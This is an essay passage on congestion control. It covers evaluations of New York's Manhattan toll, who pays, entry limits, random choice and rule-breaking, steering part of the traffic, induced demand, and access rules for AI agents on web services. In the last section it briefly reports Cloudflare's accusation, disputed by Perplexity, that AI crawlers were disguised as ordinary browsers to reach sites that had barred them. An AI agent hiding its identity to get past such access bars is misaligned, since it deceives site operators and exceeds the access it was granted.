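Since 5 January 2025, drivers of most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. The overnight rate is a quarter of that. Two riverside highways are exempt, and passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars pay a small fee per trip instead.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest evaluation so far. It used speeds from Google Maps trips and estimated from other large American cities how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll. The first row of the table is its estimate. The other rows come from the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) by the MTA, the city's transit authority, which covers the first nine or ten months.

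| Measure | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the zone | Estimate without the toll | +11% |
| Speed in the zone and on the exempt highways | 2024 | +4.6% |
| Vehicles entering the zone or using the exempt highways | Baseline from earlier counts | −11% |
| Distance driven in the zone | 2024 | −7.1% |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | 2024 | +23% |

The two figures for speed in the zone measure different things. The before-and-after figure would understate the toll's effect if traffic would otherwise have slowed down. Cook and colleagues' estimate was 15 percent in the first four months and then settled at 10 percent, which is consistent with drivers returning once they learned the streets were faster.

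Entries seem to have kept falling. *Twenty months of the toll* (SparkyData, 2026), an analysis of the toll cameras' counts, reports that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. But it also reports that the city's speed indicator for yellow taxis fell to 6.5 mph, the lowest in the public records.

Cook and colleagues found little sign that the toll had pushed traffic onto other roads, which opponents had expected it to do. On roads where at least 80 percent of drivers were going to or from the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 percent. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster. These gains are tiny for any one driver, but such trips vastly outnumber those into the zone and account for most of the total benefit to drivers. Roads outside the zone speed up because some of the cars on them are heading into it. If the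 toll removes a tenth of all trips into the zone, a road where half the cars are heading there loses a twentieth of its traffic, and everyone else on that road benefits without paying.

By contrast, *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) reports 25 percent more traffic on a sample of East River bridges. I would not put much weight on this figure, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and because the same paper puts the drop in traffic inside the zone at about 42 percent, nearly four times the official drop in entries.

 

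Pollution data give no sign of diverted traffic either. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone.

The flat rate affected the timing of trips. The MTA found that entries fell most in the first two hours of the peak toll, from 5 to 7 a.m., and fell by nearly 20 percent in the last two, from 7 to 9 p.m. Entries rose only in the hour just before the peak toll begins. The toll thus removed the most cars at times when drivers could easily shift their trips, although congestion is worst in the afternoon. Even so, Cook and colleagues found the largest gains in speed in the afternoon, presumably because removing a car from a crowded street raises speeds more.

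Time on the road is distance divided by speed, so 7.1 percent less driving at 4.6 percent higher speed implies roughly a tenth fewer cars moving in Manhattan's toll zone at any moment. Gridlock depends on this number, the accumulation, so the zone has a larger safety margin. But the evaluations don't compare accumulation with flow hour by hour, so it's unclear how close the zone was to the tipping point at the peak of its outflow curve.

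### Who pays

A common objection to tolls is that they hurt people who can neither afford nor avoid them. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, estimate that the New York toll costs travellers about $240 million a year in lost access to destinations. The losses are concentrated in Upper Manhattan, Brooklyn and Hudson County in New Jersey, among people who can't easily switch to public transport or go elsewhere.

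The usual reply is that the revenue can compensate the people made worse off. The MTA projected net revenue of $450 million a year, well above the estimated loss. Ren and colleagues calculate that either cutting the wait for public transport by half a minute or spending about $136 million a year on fare subsidies would compensate city residents as a whole. Leaving no group or county worse off would take both a cut of one to two minutes and $100 million to $300 million in subsidies. Cook and colleagues add that the speed gains were spread broadly across richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

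Ostrovsky and Yang object instead that the price per unit of congestion differs between vehicles. Under the $15 toll planned for 2031, a commuter who drives in and out pays $7.50 per trip, while a taxi passenger pays $1.25. A delivery van that enters before 5 a.m. pays $6 and can then drive around the zone all day. The current fees are 40 percent lower but have the same proportions. Private cars make up only about a third of the traffic inside the zone, so a toll aimed mainly at them does little to discourage the rest. The camera counts fit this objection. Between 2025 and 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2 percent. Milan had a similar problem. Its charge cut entries by about 14 percent in the first year, but *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) notes that many vehicles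 shifted into exempt categories.

Ostrovsky and Yang would keep the daily charge for private cars, which mostly park once they arrive, and charge commercial vehicles by the trip or the mile at peak times. Driverless cars would make this division less effective, because a private car that cruises to avoid parking fees would pay the daily toll once and then circle at no further charge. A charge by the mile would also collect little from a car moving at walking pace. Only a charge for each minute on the street would remove the incentive to seek out congested streets.

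### Limits at the entrance

A toll fixes the price and leaves the number of cars uncertain. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that limiting quantity is safer when damage rises steeply with quantity, as it does near a tipping point. In the district that can release at most 200 vehicles a minute, a toll might normally hold inflow at 180. On a day with 20 percent more demand, inflow would rise to 216 and the district would fill up. A limit at the entrances would keep inflow below 200 even on that day.

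Engineers call an entry limit perimeter control when traffic signals around a district enforce it, and ramp metering when signals on motorway ramps release cars one or two at a time. The controller requires the number of vehicles inside and the number at which outflow peaks, but not drivers' destinations or how much they value their trips.

In the example of the emptying stadium, inflow doubled from 150 to 300 vehicles a minute for 45 minutes and gridlock followed. Suppose the signals instead cap accumulation at 4,500 vehicles, a little below the peak at 5,000. The cap takes effect after about 17 minutes, and from then on the signals admit 198 vehicles a minute, as many as leave. When the surge ends, about 2,900 vehicles are waiting outside. They all get in within about 15 minutes, but new arrivals keep the queue going until about an hour after the surge ends. The cap prevents the district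 from jamming, but drivers spend about 2,100 hours in total waiting in the queue.

Minnesota tested the effect of ramp meters in autumn 2000, when its legislature had about 430 of them around Minneapolis and St. Paul switched off for several weeks. The state's consultants, Cambridge Systematics, found that letting cars enter freely reduced the traffic the motorways carried by 9 percent, and by 14 percent at peak times. Crashes in the peak period rose by 26 percent.

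The test was held because drivers hated waiting on the ramps, and the queue is the main objection to any entry limit. At 7 metres per car, the 2,900 vehicles in the example fill 20 kilometres of lane. If they block the roads out of the district, outflow falls and the limit defeats its purpose. Minnesota later capped the wait at most ramps at four minutes. The self-organising signals that Dailisan and colleagues simulated also override their normal priorities when a queue grows too long. However, such a cap releases cars into the protected area just when the area is fullest.

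A queue is also more wasteful than a toll, because the city receives the $5 that a driver pays in a toll, but nobody gains from the 15 minutes she spends at a red light. A queue also does not favour the people with the most urgent trips, though it does treat rich and poor alike.

### Random choice and the temptation to cheat

Agents could also stay below capacity by choosing at random, because the variations in their independent choices largely cancel out. If they all followed the same forecast, even a clever one, they would all make the same choice.

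Random choice leaves some capacity idle. If 100 agents share 60 units and each agent requests one with probability 0.5, overload occurs in about 2 percent of rounds, and on average ten units, a sixth of the capacity, are idle. With 10,000 agents and 6,000 units, a probability of 0.59 gives the same overload rate and leaves less than 2 percent of the capacity idle.

When agents choose between two identical roads, none gains by breaking the rule if everyone else tosses a coin, because both roads then take equally long on average. But an agent can gain by breaking the rule when requesting a scarce unit. Among the 100 agents, one that requests a unit in every round gets it about 98 percent of the time, twice as often as the agents that follow the rule. Once 20 agents do this, the overload rate is about 46 percent.

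The right probability also depends on the number of agents, which an agent may not know. Senders that back off after failed attempts don't need to know it, because each infers the crowding from its own failures. Backing off ended the Internet's congestion collapse of 1986. But here too, a sender gains by ignoring the rule, unless attempts cost something or the network penalises heavy senders.

Enforcement has to apply to whoever makes the choice. Since 1989, Mexico City has banned most cars from the roads on one weekday each week, set by the last digit of the number plate. Because the ban applies to each car rather than each driver, people can avoid it by getting another car that is banned on a different day. Lucas Davis (2008) found no evidence that the ban had improved air quality, and some evidence that households had bought additional cars.

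### Steering part of the population

In Stackelberg routing, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a controller chooses routes for a share of the traffic and the other drivers respond selfishly. On Pigou's roads, the optimum puts 500 of 1,000 drivers on the ring road, or 1,500 of 2,000. The controller sends its drivers there until it reaches that number, and any it has left over take the direct road:

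| Share controlled | Total hours, 1,000 drivers | Total hours, 2,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 840 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 750 (optimal) | 2,000 |
| 60% | 750 | 1,840 |
| 75% | 750 | 1,750 (optimal) |

With 2,000 drivers, controlling half of them has no effect, because selfish drivers take every space that the controlled ones leave on the direct road. With 10,000 drivers, the controller must control more than 90 percent of them to have any effect. Control therefore has an effect only above a threshold share of drivers, and that threshold rises with demand.

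Roughgarden proved in 2001 that on parallel roads, a controller that routes a share *β* of the traffic can always keep total travel time to at most 1/*β* times the optimum, or 4/(3 + *β*) times if delays are linear. With half the traffic, these limits are 2 and 1.14. The controller calculates the optimal flows and fills the slowest roads first. No such guarantee exists for networks in general, as Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) showed by constructing networks in which the excess travel time grows with the size of the network whatever the controller does.

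The controlled drivers also have longer trips. On Pigou's roads at *d* = 1, with half the traffic under control, their trip takes an hour, while everyone else's takes 30 minutes. Few drivers will volunteer unless somebody pays them or one company owns the cars, as with a robotaxi fleet.

A population is much easier to steer when a good equilibrium exists and the agents only have to find it. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) studies agents that get in each other's way only when they meet head-on. Suppose ten robots travel in each direction between two rooms joined by two corridors. If five from each side use each corridor, there are 50 possible encounters, but no robot gains by switching because it can meet five others in either corridor. If each direction has its own corridor, there are no encounters, and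 again no robot gains by switching. A controller can bring about this second arrangement with one instruction and doesn't need to intervene again.

### More capacity

Building more road raises the traffic load at which a network jams, but it also attracts drivers, an effect economists call induced demand. In 2011, Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving in American metropolitan areas rose roughly in proportion to the total length of motorway lanes. Some of the new traffic came from residents driving more, some from haulage and some from people moving in. If demand grows until trips are as slow as before, the larger network runs as close to its threshold as the old one did, and more cars are caught when it jams.

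A toll doesn't lose its effect the way added road capacity does. Cook and colleagues explain that drivers who return to the faster streets still have to pay, so speeds settle above their old level. A toll can therefore complement new capacity by keeping new demand from filling it.

Induced demand may be worse with software than with drivers. Drivers eventually stay at home if delays are long enough, but delays barely affect a program that works overnight. GitHub decided to plan for thirty times its earlier scale because of traffic from agents, and cheaper or faster service could attract even more traffic.

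### Access rules for AI agents with many owners

Prices work better for programs than for drivers, because a program can read a new price with every request and the service already records what the program uses. This largely removes two of Ostrovsky and Yang's practical objections. In July 2025 the network company Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a website answer an AI crawler's request with a price and deliver the page only if the crawler's owner agrees to pay. The same year, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a standard for attaching small payments to ordinary web requests.

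At its launch, pay per crawl used one flat price for a whole site. That compensates the owner, but as with any fixed toll, a request costs the same when the servers are idle as when they are about to fail. A price that follows load would be better, but programs could all wait for the same second when it drops, much as New York's drivers shift their trips to just before 5 a.m. to avoid the higher toll. Selling numbered time slots, or admitting waiting programs in random order, would spread them out.

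Rate limits are the easiest remedy to introduce, because a service can refuse excess requests without anyone's consent. But a fixed limit per agent is not enough. If a service can answer 1,000 requests per second and allows each agent one every two seconds, it is safe with 1,500 agents and overloaded with 3,000. The allowance has to shrink as the population grows, in line with *C*/*N*. Retry budgets like GitHub's don't solve this, because they don't cap the number of new requests.

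Prices and limits both fail if an owner can pass off one agent as ten, as Mexico City's households did with cars. Several proposals therefore deal with identifying agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes systems that tie an agent's actions to a person or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends existing login standards so that a service can check whom an agent acts for and what it may do. Cloudflare asks crawlers to sign their requests cryptographically.

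Voluntary identification has the same weakness as voluntary backing off. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had barred them. Perplexity disputed this. A service can encourage visitors to identify themselves by making unidentified visitors share a small allowance, but this also slows down people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

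The best way to keep agents below the threshold depends on who controls them. A company whose model runs most of the agents on a service could vary their timing and choices by default, much as a change to TCP's defaults altered the behaviour of the whole Internet. It would have some reason to do so, since its own customers would suffer most of the delay. If twenty companies ran the agents, each would bear only a small part of the delay its agents cause, and the service would have to ration access itself. Nobody controls entry to an open radio channel, so the limits have to be built into the devices, and the devices' owners can remove them.
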